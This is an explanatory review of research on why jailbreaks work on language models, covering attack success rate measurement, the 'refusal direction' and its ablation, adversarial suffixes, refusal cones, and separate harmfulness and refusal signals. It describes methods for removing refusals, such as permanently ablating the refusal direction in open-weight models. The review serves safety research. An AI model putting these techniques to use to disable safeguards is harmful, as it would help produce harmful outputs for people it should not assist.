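# Does explaining why an attack on a language model works help defenders more than attackers?

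## What counts as explaining an attack, and what counts as helping?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT came out, and researchers have since automated the search for them. Some of that research also tries to explain why the attacks work, in part by examining the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while it reads a request. The best-known explanations are that refusal depends on one direction in those states, and that harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters in them. Understanding why a safeguard fails may help a developer repair it, but it may also help an attacker break it with less effort. Deciding which side has gained more requires a definition of explanation and a way to measure success.

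### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. The list that the model computes for a token at a given layer is an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the arithmetic. Leaving aside some normalisation steps, the activation $x$ at layer $l$ becomes

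$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

where the attention component brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's numbers separately. Nothing overwrites the old activation; each layer reads from a running sum and adds to it. Researchers call that sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and starts again with the longer text.

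An activation made up of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space. Many researchers suppose that models store concepts such as truth or sentiment as directions, so that how far an activation lies along a line encodes how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means removing the part of the activation that lies along the line and watching what the model does.

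A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any text. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, usually by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual outcome as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Too much of this training makes the model over-refuse, which means it declines harmless requests as well.

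### Counting successes

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it obtains a harmful answer. Somebody, or something, has to judge which answers are harmful. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different ways of doing this in the earlier literature, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks, and they built HarmBench to replace them. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. The attack method turns each behaviour into test inputs. The target model answers each input, always choosing its most probable next token, up to a limit of 512 tokens. A judge then compares the answer with the behaviour and returns 1 or 0. For a behaviour $y$ and test inputs $x_1$ to $x_N$, the rate is

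$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ the judge's verdict. Even the token limit matters: under older scoring methods, the length of the answer alone could change the rate by up to 30%.

For most behaviours the judge is a language model, Llama 2 13B, which the team trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set, against about 70% for the older method of searching answers for stock refusal phrases. The judge counts any clear attempt at the behaviour as a success, so code that would not run still scores 1. The success rate therefore measures how often the model failed to refuse, and is a poor measure of how much harm the answers could do.

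That 93.2% has not held up well under attack conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked HarmBench's judge and three others against 6,642 human labels, on answers that five kinds of attack had drawn from four open-weight models. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. These figures understate the judges' accuracy across all answers, because the human labels cover only answers that a different judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the flat refusals that any judge gets right. The errors can still change how attacks rank. In one comparison, an attack that samples a great many attempts came first on the raw success rate and last after correction for false alarms.

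Repeated attempts can change an attack's reported success rate even with a perfect judge. An attack that works on 5% of independent attempts will work at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time, and a paper could report either figure as "the" success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rates support a comparison only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly, and that many published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which harmful requests were sent several times with no attack at all. The apparent success rate was 100% when the answers were searched for refusal phrases, 50% when a model judged them, and 42% in an informal reading by hand.

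Partly for such reasons, the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the attack success rate but interprets it alongside the rate of harmful answers to unmodified requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that HarmBench fixes the requests and the judge but not the choice among variants of the same attack, which can also change the result. A gap of a few percentage points between two papers is therefore weak evidence, while a fall from 90% to nearly zero under the same judge and the same number of attempts is much stronger.

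Defences are harder to measure than attacks, because the result depends on how hard the attacker tries. In a static test, the testers fix the attacks in advance, while in an adaptive test they redesign the attacks to beat the particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adaptively attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For most of the 12, the rate rose above 90%. Two defences that rely on how the developer arranges the model's prompt let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Both were meant to stop prompt injection, in which text from a third party hijacks a model that is working for someone else, but static tests can also overstate the strength of defences against jailbreaks. The team checked its successful attacks by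 hand, so errors by an automated judge do not explain the high rates.

Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves generous computing resources, so their results show that the defences can be broken, but not that breaking them takes little computing. They also found that people were better than software at breaking them. On a selected subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a red-teaming contest, taken together, succeeded every time. Since no such test can prove a defence sound, a durable fix is a defence that still works after independent researchers have run adaptive tests on it, and it stops counting as durable if a later attack breaks it.

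### Who can reach inside the model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers. Users send text and receive text, sometimes with token probabilities, which is called black-box access. Anyone can download, inspect and edit the weights of an open-weight model. Having the weights gives them white-box access, which means they can read every activation and compute how any change to the input would affect those activations.

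An explanation that identifies a part of the model's internals is directly useful only to someone who can access them. For a hosted model, that is the developer, who can read activations as requests come in, retrain the model or withdraw it. An outsider can study an open-weight model instead and hope that inputs that fool it will also fool the hosted one. Once the weights are public, the developer loses this advantage, because attackers can work on a private copy for as long as they like and later fixes don't change the copies they have already downloaded.

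Tests designed for hosted models can mislead when an attacker has the weights. HarmBench requires testing each model with its default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. That is sensible for a hosted model, but Arditi and colleagues point out that an attacker with the weights can leave the prompt out. Their weight-editing attack scored 22.6% on Llama-2 7B with the default prompt and 79.9% without it. On Qwen 7B the prompt made little difference (79.2% with it and 74.8% without), so the size of the error varies by model.

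Hosting also adds components around the network, such as filters that screen requests and answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model from the system built on it, and notes that an account of the model alone may explain little about a complicated system. For example, a complete theory of how the network refuses requests would not cover the filters.

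### Behavioural and mechanistic explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the most influential explanation of jailbreaks, and does so without examining the model's internals. It proposes two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can set the first two aims against the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. The model learns its abilities from far more varied data than its refusals, so it can understand some unusual inputs well enough to answer them without having learned to refuse them.

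This explanation is behavioural because it traces the failure to training and tests the idea on the model's answers. Wei and colleagues built attacks from the two hypotheses, tried them on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. Without an attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to none. The strongest single attack on each model raised the rate to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For both models, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on every request. The team ran only its top three attacks on 317 further requests, and at least one succeeded on 96% of the requests to GPT-4 and 99% of those to Claude.

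High success rates would show only that the attacks worked. The team got better evidence for its explanation from controls that kept an attack's form but changed the feature thought to make it work. On GPT-4, this cut one attack's success rate from 22% to 6% and another's from 25% to zero. The team also compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on requests disguised in a certain way. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not interpret them, so it rarely gave harmful answers, whereas GPT-4 could and complied with about a third. We would expect this if GPT-4's abilities had advanced further than its safety training, and the team argued from it that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves.

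Wei and colleagues conceded that without access to the models' internals they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Researchers still use those hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood and names the same two factors as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again by combining attacks that models resist individually. Developers can use the explanation to identify what kind of training data is missing, but it does not locate anything inside the model that they could monitor or edit.

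A mechanistic explanation counts as explaining an attack if it shows, by intervention, that the thing it names affects the model's output. Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. So if the activations for harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters, that is only a clue. It becomes part of an explanation when someone moves an activation from one cluster towards the other and the model's answer changes.

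Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting earlier philosophical work, give three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it impairs the relevant behaviour. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the input, so that inserting it where it does not belong should make the model treat the input as having a property it lacks. For harmfulness, this would mean that a probe can detect harmfulness from the pattern, removing the pattern weakens refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse a harmless request. They set a higher standard for a full causal explanation, which requires an unbroken chain from input to output. A single direction in the activations can meet all three criteria while most of that chain remains unexplained.

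### Four tests of who gained

A sound explanation may have helped nobody, or only people who would have managed without it. Four tests separate these cases, and they apply to attacks as well as defences.

The *lineage* test is whether the defence or attack was derived from the explanation. Dates and citations are weak evidence of this, since an author can cite an explanation as background or discover that it fits after the work is done. Stronger evidence is a method that depends on the thing the explanation names. The attacks in *Jailbroken* pass easily, because their designers started from the two hypotheses.

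*Counterfactual gain* is the improvement over what was possible without the explanation, under the same judge and with the same number of attempts. In *Jailbroken*, the best attack taken from a public jailbreak-sharing site had a success rate of 75% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude, compared with 94% and 84% for the paper's own attacks. Gain is harder to achieve with open-weight models, because attackers could already remove refusals by further training. A new attack on these models may not raise the success rate, but it still counts as a gain if it saves time, money or skill.

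*Durability* means that a result survives adaptive tests. A defence must meet this standard to count as a durable fix. An attack is durable if it still works after developers have trained against it. An explanation can remain useful to attackers even after a particular attack based on it stops working. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks that worked on GPT-4, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks based on the same two hypotheses succeeded against it.

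*Reach* is whether anyone uses the result outside papers, either a company that runs the defence in a product or people with no research purpose who use the attack. There is little evidence about either kind of use. Companies have reasons to keep the details of their safeguards private, and attackers have stronger reasons to hide their activity, so a lack of reported use is weak evidence that nobody uses the result.

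## What is the refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues could stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests, or make it refuse harmless ones, by changing its activations along one line, which they called the refusal direction. To find it, they computed the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests at many places in the network, then kept the difference that most reliably changed whether the model refused.

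The team's original aim, described in the April 2024 preview *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, was more ambitious. They wanted to find a "refusal circuit", the particular neurons and attention heads (the parts that make up an attention layer) that together produce a refusal. Standard methods gave them a rough outline of the circuit but little insight into it, so they turned to the activations as a whole. They supposed that many different harmful requests produce the same feature in the residual stream, and that the model refuses when this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and adding it should cause them.

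Much of this was familiar. An earlier group had extracted "harmfulness" directions from the model Vicuna 13B, and adding one raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Another group had found a refusal direction that changed a model's multiple-choice answers but did not stop it refusing in ordinary conversation. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented that he had thought it was standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. The team added evidence that removing one direction largely stops refusal in every model they tried.

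### Extracting the direction

The team studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model they used 128 harmful requests, drawn from published collections such as AdvBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They ran the model on every request and averaged the activations of each class. At layer $l$ and token position $i$, with $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ as the activation on request $t$, the two averages are

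$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

and the candidate direction is the difference in means,

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies within a class, such as the topic of a request, and leaves the systematic differences between the classes, including any that are unrelated to harm.

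The token positions that matter come after the request. A chat model's developer wraps each request in a fixed template, so the last few tokens before the answer are the same whatever the user asked. Any difference in the activations at those tokens must therefore come from the request, through the attention heads.

A model with 32 layers and five such positions would yield 160 candidates. The team used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to choose among them. They selected the candidate whose removal best prevented refusal, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it hardly changed the model's output on harmless requests. The vector is therefore computed by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, but it is called the "refusal" direction because of the effects measured in this second stage.

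### Two interventions

The first intervention adds the chosen vector to the activations at the layer it came from:

$$x' = x + r$$

The second is ablation:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one, and the number $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is the activation's distance along the line. The team ablated the direction at every layer because a later layer could otherwise add the removed component back.

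The researchers tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench and addition on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. They searched the answers to harmful requests for stock refusal phrases and used a safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to judge whether those answers were harmful. In all 13 models, ablation reduced refusals and produced harmful answers, and addition made the models refuse requests they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books on machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

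Each result would be weak evidence alone. Ablation did not stop refusals simply by damaging the models, because they still wrote coherent answers and kept most of their other abilities. They could also write refusal phrases when asked to, so ablation had not merely blocked a few words. The ablation result is needed to show that the model relies on this direction, since there may be many ways to push a network into refusing, including some that play no part in its ordinary refusals, and addition alone can't rule those out. Together the two results meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria of use and misrepresentation.

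The addition test was a little stronger in the preview than in the final paper. For the preview, the team chose each direction only for its effect when ablated, so the claim that adding it would cause refusals was a real prediction. For the paper, they screened the candidates for both effects, although they still ran the final tests on new requests.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models. Sufficiency is easy to accept if it means that adding the vector to an otherwise intact network makes the network refuse. Necessity is a stronger claim, and it looks less secure now that later work, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), has found whole families of directions that can mediate refusal. The intervention result still holds, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, because finding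 more directions does not change what happened when the team removed the first. That paper uses the same two interventions, adding a direction and ablating it, as its template for causal claims about a different behaviour.

Anyone who has the model's weights can make the ablation permanent, which removes refusals with little compute.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of several thousand, and averaged $(3,1)$ for harmful requests and $(1,1)$ for harmless ones. The difference in means is $(2,0)$, and scaling it to length one gives $\hat{r} = (1,0)$. On average, the two classes differ only in the first number, while the second encodes other information.

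Suppose a harmful request has the activation $(3.2, 0.7)$. Its distance along the refusal direction is 3.2, so ablation subtracts $(3.2, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 0.7)$. The second number stays the same, which is why the model can still answer the question. But harmless requests average 1 on the first number, so setting it to 0 moves the activation past the harmless cluster. Setting it to the harmless average instead gives $(1, 0.7)$, a point where harmless requests lie.

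| Edit | Harmful request at (3.2, 0.7) | Average harmless request at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference | (5.2, 0.7) | (3, 1) |
| Subtract the difference | (1.2, 0.7) | (−1, 1) |
| Ablate | (0, 0.7) | (0, 1) |
| Reset to the harmless average | (1, 0.7) | (1, 1) |

Subtracting the difference works well on the harmful request but badly on the harmless one, which it pushes to −1, far from both clusters. Arditi and colleagues compared subtraction with ablation and preferred ablation, largely for this reason. Ablation sets the activation along the direction to zero for every request, which erases the distinction between the classes, but it relies on zero being a reasonable value for that activation.

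Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that nothing guarantees this. Typical activations often lie far from zero, and the normal level of most behaviours in a network is not "none". Their correction adds back the harmless average along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x + \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}\nu$$

In the example, this is the reset in the last row of the table. They then add a chosen multiple of $r$. A setting of 0 puts the activation at the harmless average along the direction, and 1 puts it at the harmful average, wherever the activation started. They tested the method on ten models, and it controlled refusal more consistently than addition alone, though not perfectly. On Llama 3 8B, the settings had to go somewhat below 0 and above 1 before the model treated harmful and harmless requests nearly the same.

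Their clearest evidence comes from an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it produce strings of stray characters, while the reset left it coherent and willing to answer. This is only one model, and ablation worked on all 13 of the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested, so zero must be close enough to the direction's normal value in many networks. But a researcher who ablated the direction in the RWKV model and searched the output for refusal phrases would find none, and might conclude that the direction controlled refusal when the ablation had only broken the model.

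### What one adversarial suffix does

In the experiments so far, the researchers changed the network's internals directly. An ordinary jailbreak changes only the text, so the explanation applies to jailbreaks only if some text has a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues examined this using an adversarial suffix, a string that gets the model to comply with a harmful request when placed after it. They took a single suffix that worked consistently on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models, and compared the model's activations on harmful requests alone, on the same requests with the suffix, and on the same requests with a random suffix of equal length.

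At the last token before the answer, harmful requests lay far along the refusal direction. Adding the random suffix made little difference, but adding the adversarial suffix brought them down to about the level of harmless requests. Something specific to the adversarial suffix therefore suppressed the direction, rather than the extra text alone.

The team then identified the eight attention heads that normally write most to the direction at that token. On a plain harmful request, those heads attend to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention moved from the request to the suffix, and they wrote much less along the direction. On this account, the model answers because the heads that would normally carry the signal of a harmful request to the point where the answer begins are attending to the suffix instead.

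This explanation is satisfying but narrow. It covers one suffix on one 1.8-billion-parameter model, and the authors say it is not a comprehensive account of how such suffixes work. The measurements alone also don't show that the fall along the direction causes the model to stop refusing. The evidence for that is the earlier finding that removing the direction stops refusal.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern without adversarial text. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, they studied why models that refuse hazardous questions will often answer them when a benchmark poses them as multiple choice. They extracted a direction in nearly the same way, from prompts the model had refused and prompts it had not. They then measured how closely activations lined up with it using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a perpendicular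 one. On Llama-3.1-8B, questions that the model mostly refused in open form scored about 0.11 to 0.12 in that form but below 0.04 as multiple choice, close to the 0.03 of a harmless control.

They also disabled the heads that push the model towards an answer letter. This raised the probability of a typical opening word of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers did almost nothing. So competition from another task can keep refusal from forming, but reducing that competition restored only a little of the refusal. On Qwen3-8B, the measurements along the refusal direction were so weak and noisy that the team called them only suggestive.

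### The direction and the two clusters

The refusal direction is a difference in means, the line from the centre of one group to the centre of another, so it is clearly related to the finding that harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters. In their preview, Arditi and colleagues plotted the last-token activations along the axis of greatest variation. That axis alone separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means.

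Other groups had found the clusters using different methods. For *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions. Each harmful question was paired with a harmless one that used the same verb, and the average lengths were almost equal, at 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. Even with these controls, a straight boundary largely separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones in eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each.

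Yet without a safety prompt (standing instructions to decline harmful requests), four of the eight models complied with more than half of the harmful questions. A model's activations can therefore differ between harmful and harmless requests even when it answers the harmful ones. Adding a safety prompt moved the activations for all the questions, including the harmless ones, in a direction along which refusals became more likely. This direction differed from the one separating harmful from harmless questions, and the prompt did not noticeably sharpen the boundary between them. The direction that separates the two clusters is therefore not necessarily a refusal direction, which is why Arditi and colleagues' second stage matters so much.

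The clusters seem to predate safety training. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the activations of models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers passed 95% accuracy within the first several layers, and they were about as accurate on base models, which have had no safety training, as on the chat versions. Arditi and colleagues also found that the direction they had extracted from a chat model separated harmful from harmless requests in its base model.

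Safety training then appears to build on this difference. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small models on an artificial language in which they could define exactly which instructions were unsafe, and checked some of the results on Llama 2 and Llama 3. They measured where a request $x$ falls between the clusters by comparing the distances from its activation $a(x)$ to the two averages:

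$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_{\text{safe}} \rVert$$

A negative value means the request lies nearer the unsafe cluster. The harmful request in the two-dimensional example scores −1.86 before any edit and +1.72 after the reset. Jain and colleagues found that stronger safety training pushed the clusters further apart. In the artificial setting, successful jailbreaks produced activations closer to those of safe requests, and more effective types of attack left a smaller gap. The suffix on Qwen 1.8B had a similar effect, measured along a direction instead of by distance.

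*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) gives some support from larger models. It compares activations before and after alignment training and subtracts the change shared by harmful and harmless requests. The main direction of the remaining change has an average cosine similarity with Arditi and colleagues' direction of 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B, 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would score close to zero, so even 0.50 is well above chance, but a single direction describes the effect of training much less well on Qwen than on the other two models.

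There is serious reason for caution about all of these clusters, because harmful and harmless test requests usually come from different collections, which differ in style as well as content. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that told the two apart with over 98% accuracy on familiar data. They then replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the phrasing. On rewritten AdvBench requests, one probe for Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled only 21% as harmless. When the team rephrased the same innocent requests, accuracy rose to 96%. A crude classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original test. In plots of the activations, the innocent rewrites fell among the harmful requests.

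When asked directly whether a request was harmful, the models themselves answered correctly at least 96% of the time on both kinds of data. So the information was available somewhere in the network, but the probes had learned something easier.

Zheng and colleagues' matched pairs make it unlikely that phrasing explains all of the separation. But Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from AdvBench and similar collections and their harmless ones from Alpaca, so their difference in means may well partly reflect phrasing. The interventions still support the claim that this vector changes refusal, but they don't show that the vector contains nothing else or that it would pick out a harmful request written in an unfamiliar style.

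### What the direction might mean

Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" for convenience and make no claim about what the direction represents. They say that it may stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that people could easily interpret. The refusals they induced do not show which is right. Gemma's response that a list of books would be harmful is what one would expect if the added vector meant "this is harmful", but also if it meant "refuse", because models learn to give harm as their reason for refusing.

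If the direction represents harm, an attack that suppresses it stops the model from representing the request as harmful, but if it represents the decision to refuse, the model may still represent the request as harmful and comply anyway. The earlier experiments on Vicuna fit the second possibility better, since adversarial suffixes reduced that model's refusals while its harmfulness directions still classified the requests correctly. Refusal may also not be one thing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 categories and finds a distinct direction for each.

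The researchers used several rules of thumb to choose the vector. They regard the result as proof that such a direction exists, but they don't claim that their method is the best way to extract it. They tested only open-weight models and warned that larger or proprietary ones might differ. They also didn't know how a model computes the direction from the words of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. But they had found a point in the middle of the process where a small change has a large effect, and anyone with the weights can make that change without understanding the rest.

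## How complete are the explanations of jailbreaks?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction from a model's activations can stop the model from refusing requests. They did not show that it is the only direction with this effect, or that most jailbreaks work by suppressing it. Later studies have found many more directions that control refusal, a separate signal for harmfulness, and attacks that seem to succeed in different ways.

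### One direction or many?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Instead of averaging activations, they trained a set of perpendicular vectors $b_1$ to $b_k$ and considered every direction of the form

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

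Such a region is a cone, which is a single direction if there is one vector, as in the original account, and the wedge between two vectors at right angles if there are two. The wedge contains infinitely many directions. The weights $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative because reversing a vector would push the model away from refusal instead of towards it.

To test a cone, the team sampled 256 directions from it, ablated each one and measured the attack success rate. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

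Ablating any one of the directions is enough to stop the refusal, so refusal behaves more like a chain that fails when a single link breaks. If the extra directions were spares, the remaining ones would still produce the refusal. The comparison is rough because perpendicular directions need not be independent, so removing one may change how much of another the later layers write. Still, the finding helps an attacker who has the weights, because they need to find only one of the many directions.

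*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The categories include hate speech, crime, unqualified professional advice, requests too incomplete to answer, requests for things the model cannot do, and harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Hate speech and crime were close, at 0.92, while incomplete requests and wrongly refused ones were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling error does not explain the differences, because fresh samples from a single category gave directions with similarities of about 0.95 or more.

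Adding any of these directions still had much the same effect. At the strongest setting, every direction made Gemma refuse more than 90% of harmful requests and nearly as large a share of harmless ones. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since differences can't show when a model refuses everything. At a medium setting, the directions from safety categories made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of harmless requests, while the direction from incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. But with each direction, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, though at different rates as the strength increased. The wording of the refusals differed more clearly. One direction made Gemma explain that it was only an AI, and another made it say that it did not understand.

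Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. On Gemma, removing a direction from a single category never stopped more than about 14% of refusals, and usually stopped fewer than 5%. The effect depended heavily on the choice of examples. Two directions came from the same collection of requests, each computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones. Removing one stopped 2% of refusals, while removing the other, which came from a curated sample, stopped 76%. Removing the curated direction stopped 96% of refusals on safety and content grounds, but only 25% of refusals of requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities.

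The paper argues that all the categories share a common core of refusal. It cites its main table, where a direction built from an even mix of the 11 categories stops 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In the appendix, however, those figures belong to more selective samples, and the even mix averages only 27% to 46%. The team also found evidence for a core using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of more interpretable features. The features most associated with refusal overlapped heavily across categories. But the ablation results support the narrower conclusion that one well-chosen direction can control most refusals of harmful requests, which is not a general theory of why models decline to answer.

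### Harmfulness and refusal

The original experiments did not establish whether the refusal direction represents harm or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a signal for each, at different places in the prompt. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the template that follows it. Harm and refusal usually occur together, so the team also collected harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

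The model's activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template. Harmful requests that the model had answered lay closer to other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that it had wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The difference in means at each position gives a direction, and on Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

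Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed a request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the request was harmless, such as how to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

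This is good evidence that the directions differ, because a direction that meant "harmful" should have pushed the model towards "Certainly". It is weaker evidence for the further claim that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement. "No" is the correct answer about the cake, but it is also a typical word of refusal, so the model would give it whether its judgement had stayed the same or the direction had simply made that word more likely. A reader of the team's online summary objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The team replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional, and that the direction may work shallowly, by prompting words of refusal.

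Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of risk, while harmfulness directions vary more. This seems to conflict with the study of 11 categories. Most of the conflict disappears when only harmful requests are compared, because that study found nearly the same refusal directions for hate speech and crime, and its widest gaps involved refusals that had little to do with safety.

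Separate encoding of harmfulness and refusal may also settle an older disagreement about what jailbreaks change. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) reported that Vicuna 13B could still recognise harmful requests when suffixes were added, whereas Arditi and colleagues' suffix made such requests look harmless along the refusal direction. Both results can be true if a suffix suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal mostly intact.

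The two older studies used different models and suffixes, so together they cannot confirm this. Zhao and colleagues measured both signals on the same jailbreak prompts and found that refusal was low overall while harmfulness stayed high for some of them. Even training a model to comply with harmful requests hardly changed its harmfulness signal. But when the team used that signal to classify persuasion attacks that had succeeded against Qwen2, 75% were labelled harmful and the rest harmless.

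*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) measured how harmful the activations looked on successful attacks against seven models, including Vicuna 13B, which Zou and colleagues had studied. Effective attacks reduced the harmfulness signal in most of the models, and the reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B. This variation between models is a further problem for the simple explanation.

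Some of this may be a matter of degree, because a request can move towards the harmless cluster and still lie on the harmful side. It may also matter where harmfulness is measured. Ball and colleagues took their main harmfulness vector from the end of the instruction and validated it by showing that adding it caused refusals, so it may include part of what Zhao and colleagues would call refusal. When Ball and colleagues averaged over the whole request instead, harmfulness fell less in every model but one.

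Other evidence suggests that both kinds of failure occur. *HARC* (2026) plots jailbreaks by the strength of their harmfulness and refusal signals, and reports that different classes of attack fall in different regions. Some suppress the harmfulness signal and others the refusal signal, in both cases before the model starts to respond.

*Minionese* tested attacks that change the language of a request, using 18 languages and three models, and makes a similar distinction. When requests were translated into languages with moderately little training data, probes could still detect harmfulness, but the signal did not reach far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Rewriting requests in a different script often made the harmfulness signal itself collapse. Mixing languages within a request seemed to work in a third way that depended little on the quality of either signal. The boundary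 between the first two failures is less certain than this description suggests, because the paper's harmfulness probes read the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal to be the stronger influence.

Separate encoding explains how Zou et al. and Arditi et al. could both have been right, but it does not imply that jailbreaks in general leave a model's recognition of harm intact.

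### Do different attacks share a mechanism?

Ball and colleagues think that many jailbreaks work in similar ways. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they averaged the difference between a model's activations on the same request with and without the attack, and called the result a jailbreak vector. Vectors from different types pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 on the four models that were easiest to attack.

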